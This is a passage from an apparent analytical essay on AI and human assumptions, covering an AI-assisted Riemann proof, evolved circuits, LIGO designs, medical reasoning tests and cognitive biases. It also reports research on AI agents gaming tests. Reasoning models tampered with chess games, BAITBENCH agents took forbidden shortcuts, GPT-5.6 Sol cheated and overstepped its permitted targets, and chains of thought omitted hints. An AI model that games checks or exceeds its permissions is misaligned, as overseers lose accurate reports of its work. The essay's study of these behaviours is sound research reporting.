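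The rule would have delayed Sernau and Rubinstein's work if Alpöge had applied it to the release itself, because they could start only once the code was public. It makes more sense for journals, where an editor can wait. Meanwhile, others have begun giving the talks. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

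In one early extension, the company Axiom took within ten days the method to another version of the hypothesis, for whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems. The method can evidently do more than it was built for. But the extension is weaker evidence that people have learned the method than the sum-product counterexamples that followed the unit distance proof, because Axiom builds AI systems that prove theorems, while the sum-product proof was almost entirely human work.

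### Whether the proof exposed an assumption

The Riemann hypothesis was true, unlike Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so specialists had been trying to prove a true statement. If they shared an unexamined assumption, it must have been about what a proof would require.

In March 2026, Williams reports, Tao said mathematicians were pretty sure that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. In October he said the problem was still out of AI's reach, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year someone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

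The forecasts about timing were wrong. The belief about new mathematics is harder to judge. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians so far can't see any new kind of mathematics in the proof. But Tao had allowed for a new connection instead of new mathematics, and using theta lifts to supply the multiplicity in Stepanov's method may turn out to be one.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, measured how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. He compared Lean versions of five proofs, two that AI helped to find and three that people found alone. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and had a program assign each Lean file to one of them, based on the file's name and the names of the results inside. The Riemann proof scored highest on both of his measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields.

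Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. It was also cruder for two of the five proofs, Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. Sorting by name can be very inaccurate. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the same code, uses a different automatic classifier, which agrees with a language model's reading of a file only about half the time. Zador also analysed the original code, and Sernau's team removed nearly all of that code. Repeating the comparison on the shortened version would show whether the breadth comes from the argument or from code the proof doesn't need.

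Other evidence does suggest breadth. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A person could spend a career learning that much, so Claude's main advantage may have been that it already knew it. Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute force of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. That doesn't fit Alpöge's account very well. He describes following an analogy with Stepanov's method from one setting to the next, which is how mathematicians often work.

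One feature of the proof resembles the unit distance case. There the model let the degree of the number field grow, and here Claude let the number of theta lifts grow with the size of the problem. Mathematicians may have a habit of keeping such quantities small, because calculations with a thousand lifts are miserable to do by hand. This is speculation from two examples, and Alpöge suspects that he built odd and unnecessary choices into the argument. If the long chain of lifts remains after others simplify the proof, the case for such a habit will be stronger. If someone finds a short proof without the chain, specialists will have to look elsewhere for what they had missed.

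## Designs and loopholes: solutions that ignored unstated rules

A Go player wants little more from a move than help winning under the rules, so a strange move that helps, such as move 37, is welcome. Engineers rarely state their goals so completely. An engineer who asks for a circuit that can tell two tones apart also wants it to work in a warm room and on another chip, but may not think to say so. A computer that searches for anything meeting the stated goal may ignore an engineer's mistaken beliefs, but it may just as easily ignore these unstated wishes, since neither is part of the stated goal.

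### A circuit with no clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that no person designed. It ran on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells software can set to perform simple logical operations and pass the results to their neighbours. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. The circuit had to distinguish between two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

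A designer would normally include a clock or other timing component so the circuit could measure the length of each cycle, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell responds within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts 200,000 times as long, and many people thought the cells alone couldn't do it.

He bred the circuit. A string of 1,800 bits determined how the 100 cells were set, and he started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was roughly

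| average output at 1,000 cycles − average output at 10,000 cycles |

The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, often by joining part of one parent to part of another. Each of these 49 also had two or three random bit changes.

Before the successful run, a quirk of the measurement gave a small positive score to circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the population couldn't improve on them. Thompson closed this loophole by adjusting the formula so that copying scored zero. In the successful run, the output looked right on an oscilloscope after about 3,500 generations, and the last stray spikes had gone by 4,100.

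Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing cells at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of them. Some of these had no connecting path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Digital designers assume that a cell's output is either 0 or 1, and that cells affect each other only through the wires meant for the purpose. They know that silicon doesn't behave so neatly. But Thompson explains that without these assumptions, a person would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit at every stage of the design. Designers therefore divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and build up from them.

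The restrictions also make a design less dependent on the details of one piece of silicon, a benefit the evolved circuit lacked. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when a 60-watt bulb was beside the chip or the laboratory windows were open on a cool evening. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected similar trouble on a different chip but didn't test one in this experiment.

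Engineers who thought the task was impossible without a clock were mistaken, but they had good reason to want circuits that work on more than one chip.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have had a more useful surprise from the same kind of search. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, or ripples in space-time, by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors.

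Even ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, too many to test one by one, so the researchers simulated a grid of optical parts whose settings could all vary smoothly. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so adjusting the settings can turn one layout into another. The computer could then improve a layout in small steps, while penalties in the score kept the laser power within safe limits. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

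The comparison was a fair one. The researchers took Voyager, a design for a next-generation LIGO detector, and tuned more than fifty of its settings for each kind of signal. Any remaining advantage therefore had to come from the layout. About 50 layouts beat the tuned Voyager, and at the best frequencies the leading ones were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive. For the signal that follows a collision of two neutron stars, the average gain was 4.1. A detector that can see 4.1 times as far covers

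4.1³ ≈ 69

times the volume of space, and should observe about that many times more collisions. (Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page from Adhikari's research group, puts the gain at about 50.)

These are predictions from a simulator, and nobody has built any of the detectors. The simulation leaves out some sources of noise, including the thermal motion of the mirrors' suspensions and the systems that keep the mirrors aligned. Rana Adhikari gave a more modest estimate for the existing observatory, telling Quanta Magazine in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had had these ideas.

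LIGO sends light from one laser to a beam splitter, which divides it between the arms. In most of the new designs the researchers examined, each arm has its own laser, which sends light in from the side. Adhikari says he would have called such a design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. His team took months to understand what it did. One design sent the light through an extra three-kilometre loop before the detector. It probably relied on a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. The idea behind the proof about primitive sets was also already in the human literature.

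Physicists understand only a few of the designs. Krenn and colleagues explain three, after simplifying them by hand. Simplifying the neutron-star design halved its sensitivity, which cuts the observable volume by a factor of eight, so making it understandable lost most of the predicted gain. In 2026, Klimesch and Krenn still argued in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that physicists would need new tools to understand and exploit such designs.

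Mario Krenn's group used a program to design a smaller experiment, which would entangle two particles of light that had never met. Entangled particles are linked so that measuring one seems to settle the result for the other. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed a method in the early 1990s. The program's layout was simpler and looked so unfamiliar that Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong", but a team in China built it in 2024 and it worked.

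The detector search had loopholes too. When the researchers calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search produced useless designs that responded in very narrow bands at exactly those frequencies. Testing 100 frequencies stopped this. Later, the team found that heat in the mirrors would add too much noise to its simplified designs because their light paths were very short. It raised the minimum length from ten centimetres to five metres and ran the optimisation again. The same search that broke an unnecessary convention about where laser light enters had also produced designs too noisy to use.

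### Scores that differ from the goal

Specification gaming occurs when a program raises its score in a way nobody wanted. The best-known example, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

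Programs learn faster if they receive some reward on the way to a goal, but DeepMind (2020) explains that such rewards can change which strategy is best. There is a known way to prevent this. The designer gives every position a value and pays for each move only the change in value:

reward for a move = value of new position − value of old position

If rewards depended only on changes in the boat's position along the course, circling would earn nothing overall, because the boat would end where it started. But the targets in CoastRunners gave points again each time the boat circled.

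Designers can't expect to solve the problem in general by choosing scores more carefully. Suppose a program's score ranks strategies differently from a measure of what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if the program can choose from all possible strategies, including random mixtures, some change of strategy will raise the score while making the result worse, unless the score or the measure rates everything the same. If the program can choose only from a limited list of strategies, an imperfect score can be safe.

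Human habits therefore have a use that is missing from the optimistic argument. A person who considers only ways of racing round the course can treat points as a fair measure of progress, because the two mostly go together in those strategies. A program without that habit also searches strategies in which points are a poor measure of progress.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* also mentions a circuit that was supposed to evolve into an oscillator and instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Like Thompson's circuit, it used physical effects that a designer would have excluded. But Thompson's circuit did its job with the resources on the chip, while the radio circuit would presumably stop working if someone switched off the computers.

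According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, researchers often see their evolving programs subvert their intentions or exploit unnoticed bugs, but these surprises rarely fit into a scientific paper, and people fix the bug and carry on. Thompson's copying circuits and the narrow-band detectors almost went unreported too, since each gets only a sentence or two in its paper, to explain a technical setting. Anecdotes therefore show that loopholes occur but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

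### How often current models do it

Thompson's program had no information that he would want his circuit to work on other chips. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, but some have still cheated at chess. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues found that when some reasoning models (language models trained to write a long chain of thought) were losing, they tampered with the game instead of looking for better moves.

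That was a single artificial setting. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, ran a larger test with seven AI agents from early 2026. The agents had to write programs that predict a number from a table of data, and they could check their results on a public test. In one task, each record belonged to a source, such as a particular user, and the number to predict was

(a part that depends on the record's features) + (a fixed offset for that user) + noise

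Because the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could score well by looking up a user's earlier results. That method fails on a hidden test with new users, whose offsets nobody can know. In half of the runs, the instructions also prohibited relying on this kind of overlap.

| Agent | Took the shortcut, no rule stated | Took the shortcut, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
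| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Across both conditions, the agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The tasks contained deliberate bait, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. The agents had been asked to raise the public score, and the shortcut raised it, so taking it was arguably defensible when no rule forbade it. But instructions that ruled it out lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points. Most of the agents also noticed the problem. In the runs that both of the study's AI judges classed as cheating, six of the seven agents each named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time.

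The way developers train these models is probably part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of mostly older models, before and after reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. It is meant to make models better at finding solutions that score well, which include loopholes.

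Results for newer models are mixed. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR also estimates how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to succeed at it 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and roughly ten times that if it counts as success. OpenAI reports a large improvement for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on one of the company's own tests. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

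### Whether loopholes are useful

An optimist can argue that a loophole is useful because it reveals a rule that people had relied on without stating. This fairly describes what happened with Thompson's scoring formula and the detector search. In both cases, the researchers got a bad solution, saw what was missing, and changed the score or the limits of the search.

But they had to notice that something was wrong. A burning boat going in circles is easy to notice, but the team found the thermal noise in the detector designs only by calculating it. People reviewing the work of a capable model will miss some loopholes, especially if they see only the final result.

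Once people know the rule, they also have to get the machine to follow it. Thompson could change the formula so that copying no longer raised the score, but adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't change how the score is calculated, so the shortcut still works. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request evidently didn't help much. OpenAI's result with GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers can reduce a particular kind of overreach once they know about it, but it doesn't show that the model will respect a rule nobody has thought to test.

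Even when people can fix a loophole, they may learn little from it. OpenAI's researchers learned from the boat that their score was faulty, but they learned nothing about racing. MIRI describes OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures because a scoring system favoured answers that did. People already knew that answers shouldn't contain irrelevant goblins. Statisticians also knew long before *BAITBENCH* that a test is worthless if its answers leak into the training data. Physicists, by contrast, did learn something about detectors from the detector designs.

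A result that breaks a habit doesn't show whether the habit was a mistake. People have to ask what the habit was for, and sometimes they can test the answer. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, with a score that rewarded circuits for working on all of them. The circuits still wouldn't have to follow the designers' rules about clocks and clean signals. If one of them worked under all these conditions, engineers could drop those rules for such circuits without losing the reliability they wanted. If none did, that would be some evidence that the rules had been protecting reliability.

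## Language models: reasoning learned from human text

Unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, a large language model has learned from engineering textbooks and a vast amount of other human writing, and it often works through problems in words. People who doubt that such a model can expose human assumptions give two opposite reasons.

One concern is that language models are too much like people. If they learned to reason from human text, they may have picked up its habits, as Silver and Sutton fear, and will miss what people miss. The other is that they are becoming too unlike people. Developers now train them heavily by rewarding correct answers, and that reward doesn't require the reasoning before the answer to make sense to a reader.

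### Errors that people also make

Most people can tell that this argument is invalid: all students read, some people who read are professors, therefore some students are professors. If we replace "are professors" with "write essays", the conclusion sounds true, and many people accept the argument although its logic hasn't changed. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

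In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave problems like this to people and several language models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Both people and models did better when the logical answer was also the believable one, and their main error was to accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

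Another task used four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but people often choose the D and the 3. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got this right less than half the time. People find the task much easier when the rule is about the legal drinking age and the cards show drinks and ages. Most of the models also did clearly better with realistic rules.

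Those models are now very old. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 newer ones on arguments of the first kind. Twelve still did worse when logic and belief conflicted, but the size of the effect varied enormously:

| Model | Correct when logic and belief agree | Correct when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
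| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

So the best models had almost stopped making this error by the end of 2025. Similarly, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer fall for the classic tests of human bias. But psychologists have discussed those tests in print for decades, so a model may pass them because it already knows the answers.

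Results on less familiar tests are more mixed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *DERELAB* (2026) found it in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task when models had to revise a belief in response to contrary evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that could search for information and detected it in six of the nine with usable results. The effect was 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Opus 5 showed none. Both models presumably learned from much the same kind of text, so human text alone can't explain the difference, and later training probably matters a great deal.

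Researchers also disagree about what models learn from human text. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy human biases even from texts that describe them as biases, so training on research about bad decisions makes the models' decisions worse. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models on 30 items and found that they mostly erred in the opposite direction from people. The exception was anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards a number mentioned earlier. A model that overcorrects for a human bias doesn't share it, though its answers may be no better.

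### Medical questions with a familiar wrong answer

The Einstellung effect is a closer test of the optimistic argument than these biases, because it concerns experts and the methods they normally rely on. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions written to trigger it. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert. Doctors learn to suspect bleeding in the brain and order a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so such bleeding is impossible, and the right answer is to gather more information.

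Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions, while the best models scored 48% to 52%. OpenAI's o1 did badly on a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. It followed the usual routine of repeating a doubtful measurement, and suggested taking it on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

Several of the same researchers soon repeated the test with newer models. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, not significantly different from the physicians' 66%. On the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians had got wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25% over repeated runs.

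This comparison somewhat favors the model, since the researchers chose the questions based on the physicians' mistakes, and the sample of five physicians is very small. But a model that had only absorbed physicians' habits should have missed most of the same questions. It reliably answered more than half of them correctly, which is evidence against the strong form of the first objection.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with a design that resembles the chess experiments of Bilalić and colleagues. They made 5,383 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case has an ordinary diagnosis, and the other is nearly identical but has a few decisive symptoms that point to a different disease. They counted how often a model that had solved the ordinary case gave the same diagnosis for the altered one.

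GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the ordinary cases correctly. In the pairs where it did, it repeated that diagnosis for the altered case 52% of the time and diagnosed the altered case correctly only 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive symptoms.

Like the chess masters, the models could apparently recognise many of the answers they missed. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had checked the altered cases, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new disease.

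However, the researchers deliberately chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable, and they compared models only with one another. The results show that models have their own Einstellung effect, but not whether it is stronger or weaker than a physician's or would lead to the same mistakes.

### Errors that models share with one another

Asking another company's model can reveal one model's blind spot only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more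 often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

Comparing accurate models takes some care, because they will often agree just by being right. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right or both be wrong on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. A fair measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

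(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of the questions, the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They too found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

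Goel and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model's answers 71% correct and a large Llama model's 67% correct, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate. The preference remained after they allowed for accuracy, and it extended to similar models from other families. A model asked to assess another's unusual idea may therefore favour ideas it would have produced itself.

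The pattern persists in models from 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a standard formula, three such judges provide about as much independent evidence as

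3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

judges. The errors of leading models had almost no correlation with those of small open models (0.07), so the questions that defeated the leaders weren't simply the ones that every model finds hard.

A larger comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), tested 67 models from 21 makers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, about 5% of the total and more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

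Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of this. If several models that are nearly always right agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key is worth rechecking. Such mistakes would also make the most accurate models look the most alike, because those models would have few other errors.

Models don't share every kind of error. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined unusual translations that four models produced from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 150 passages that at least one model seriously mistranslated, 132 were seriously mistranslated by only one. But where researchers have compared models with people, the models look more uniform than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

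This doesn't show that models share people's assumptions. When people write the answer key, an answer counts as an error only if well-informed people get the question right. The errors that models share on such tests are like the ring in Go, which KataGo, Leela Zero and other programs all misjudged although a beginner could see it. If models shared a mistaken belief with the whole profession, the key would contain the same mistake and their answer would be marked correct. Problems where the profession had gone wrong provide better evidence, and in the work on primitive sets and unit distances, language models did pursue approaches that specialists had not.

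### Why the reasoning could become unreadable

The second objection starts from the reinforcement learning that developers use on reasoning models. In its simplest form, a program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one:

reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if it isn't

The chain of thought affects the reward only by leading to a right or wrong answer. Training therefore reinforces a private abbreviation or a sudden change of language in a successful attempt as much as it reinforces a clear explanation.

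*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives two reasons why chains of thought have nevertheless stayed mostly readable. One is that models learn from human text before this training begins, and they tend to keep using words as people do.

Hard problems also force models to write down intermediate results. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing each piece of text. A longer calculation has to pass through the chain of thought, because the model can return a late result to the start of the network only by writing it and reading it back. Some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the text, though people may not be able to understand it.

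The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. But its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the switching to the model having learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

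DeepSeek corrected this in its next model, R1, which it first trained on thousands of readable examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that some of these were R1-Zero's own chains of thought, which people had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* says that encouraging a consistent language lowered performance. The finished R1 still scored 79.8% in the competition, more than R1-Zero, but it had received so much other training that comparing the two models doesn't show how much making R1 readable lowered its performance.

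R1-Zero's reasoning is only mildly alien. Someone who reads English and Chinese could presumably follow much of it, and DeepSeek's staff were able to correct it by hand. Korbak and colleagues worry more about later models, which could drift further from ordinary language with much more training of this kind. Developers are also experimenting with models that reason in continuous quantities, as Silver and Sutton predict, and such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

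Rewarding a model directly for a clear or inoffensive chain of thought may teach it to write reasoning that looks good but has less to do with how it reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore call readable chains of thought a "fragile" opportunity. They mainly want to catch misbehaviour, since models that cheat have often written plainly that they intend to. Someone hoping to learn a new idea from a model also depends on this text.

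### How readable and faithful the texts are

Researchers distinguish a readable chain of thought from a faithful one, which reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured something close to readability in 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. They cut each one off at various points, gave the beginning to a much weaker model, and checked whether that model could then solve the problem.

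More accurate models tended to write chains that helped readers less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh for how much its chains helped. There were large exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and wrote the most helpful chains. Its chains were also long and repetitive, while some of the least helpful chains were short. Strong models may do what human experts do and leave out steps that only a weaker reader needs. The readers in this experiment were small language models, so the ranking might be different for people.

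Tests of faithfulness often plant a hint in the question and check whether the model reports using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found three models that mentioned the hint in 93% to 98% of their chains of thought but in at most about 5% of their final answers. Someone who read only the answers would have seen almost no sign of the hint's influence. Estimates of faithfulness also depend on the scoring method. One automatic method put the overall rate at 70% and another at 83%.

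A stricter test is whether the model needed the steps it wrote. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, and calls such reasoning "decorative". For DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics, 91% to 93% of the steps were necessary.

The model that relied most on its written reasoning was one that DeepSeek had trained to get answers right, which counts against the second objection. The low figures for the other models are less alarming than they look because the tests used easy tasks, such as school mathematics and judging whether a review is positive. A strong model can probably do these without writing anything down. If Korbak and colleagues are right, the written steps should matter much more on a problem that takes hours.

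*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) raises a more serious problem for people who want to learn from a model. It measured how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer, then tested whether anyone could identify the important steps from the text alone. This worked reasonably well for wrong answers but hardly at all for right ones. People can therefore read all of a successful chain of thought without knowing which idea made it succeed. Tao made the same complaint about AI-written proofs.

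Outsiders usually can't read the full reasoning of the most capable models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because users outside the companies see only summaries of their reasoning. Much of this opacity comes from decisions that the companies could reverse.

### The price of reasoning that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a method in which one model, the prover, writes solutions and another, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. The prover has an honest role, in which it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a deceptive role, in which it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that do. The verifier learns not to be fooled by the deceptive solutions, so the honest prover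 has to make the correctness of its solutions easy to see.

The drawback is a loss of accuracy, which researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests that it arises largely because one model has to be both right and easy to check. In the paper's method, one model solves the problem and a second, the translator, rewrites the finished solution so that a verifier can check it. In the experiments, this made solutions easier to check without lowering accuracy, since the translator can't change what the solver found. The paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

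A translator's version needn't reflect how the solver found its answer, so it is a poor way to catch a model that is hiding something. That matters much less for learning. Lichtman and Sothanaphan acted as translators when they rewrote GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets, and other mathematicians learned from the rewritten version without knowing where the model had got the idea. If programs can translate well, people could learn even from quite strange reasoning, provided that some version of it fits into steps they can follow.

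### Whether both objections can hold of one model

The two objections are compatible because the first concerns which ideas a model considers and the second concerns how it writes them down. A model could have conventional ideas and still write them in a form that people can't read.

GPT-5 nearly has both faults. It often kept to the familiar diagnosis in the altered medical cases, and outsiders can read only a summary of its reasoning. The model that refuted the unit distance conjecture largely avoided both, because it looked where few specialists had and mathematicians could follow its chain of thought.

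There is only weak evidence that rewarding correct answers loosens a model's ties to human habits and human language at the same time. Reasoning models did better than others on the medical questions of Shidara and colleagues, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* compared four pairs of reasoning and ordinary models and found the reasoning models no less biased. Developers could therefore make a model harder to read without freeing it from the habits it learned from people.

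That would be the worst combination, because readable reasoning helps people notice an inherited habit. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake as o1 about the amputated limb, and the researchers could see why because its chain of thought contained the false claim that a blood-pressure cuff works on the forehead.

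## Checking an answer without following the reasoning

The number 8,051 equals 83 × 97, and anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. Finding the factors takes longer. A person who divides by one prime after another reaches 83 on the 23rd try. Someone quicker might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, a difference of two squares:

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

People can check some answers without following the reasoning that produced them. For example, they can check the proposed factors of a number by multiplying them together, regardless of how the factors were found.

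Checking an answer is different from following the reasoning behind it, but the opposing view tends to conflate the two when it holds that stranger reasoning is harder to check. Strange reasoning does make an answer harder to check if the only way to check it is to retrace the reasoning. Otherwise the difficulty depends on the question. For example, the claim that 8,053 is prime comes with no factors to multiply. To confirm it by hand, a person has to try dividing by all 24 primes up to 89 (or know some number theory), even if the reasoning behind the claim was ordinary.

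Following the reasoning matters more for learning. Multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer doesn't help someone factor the next number. If they understand the trick with squares, they can factor 9,991 in their head, because it is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103.

### When opacity matters

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given human nature, could never know them all. His examples are computer simulations, which take too many steps too quickly for any group of people to follow. People then have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which he calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

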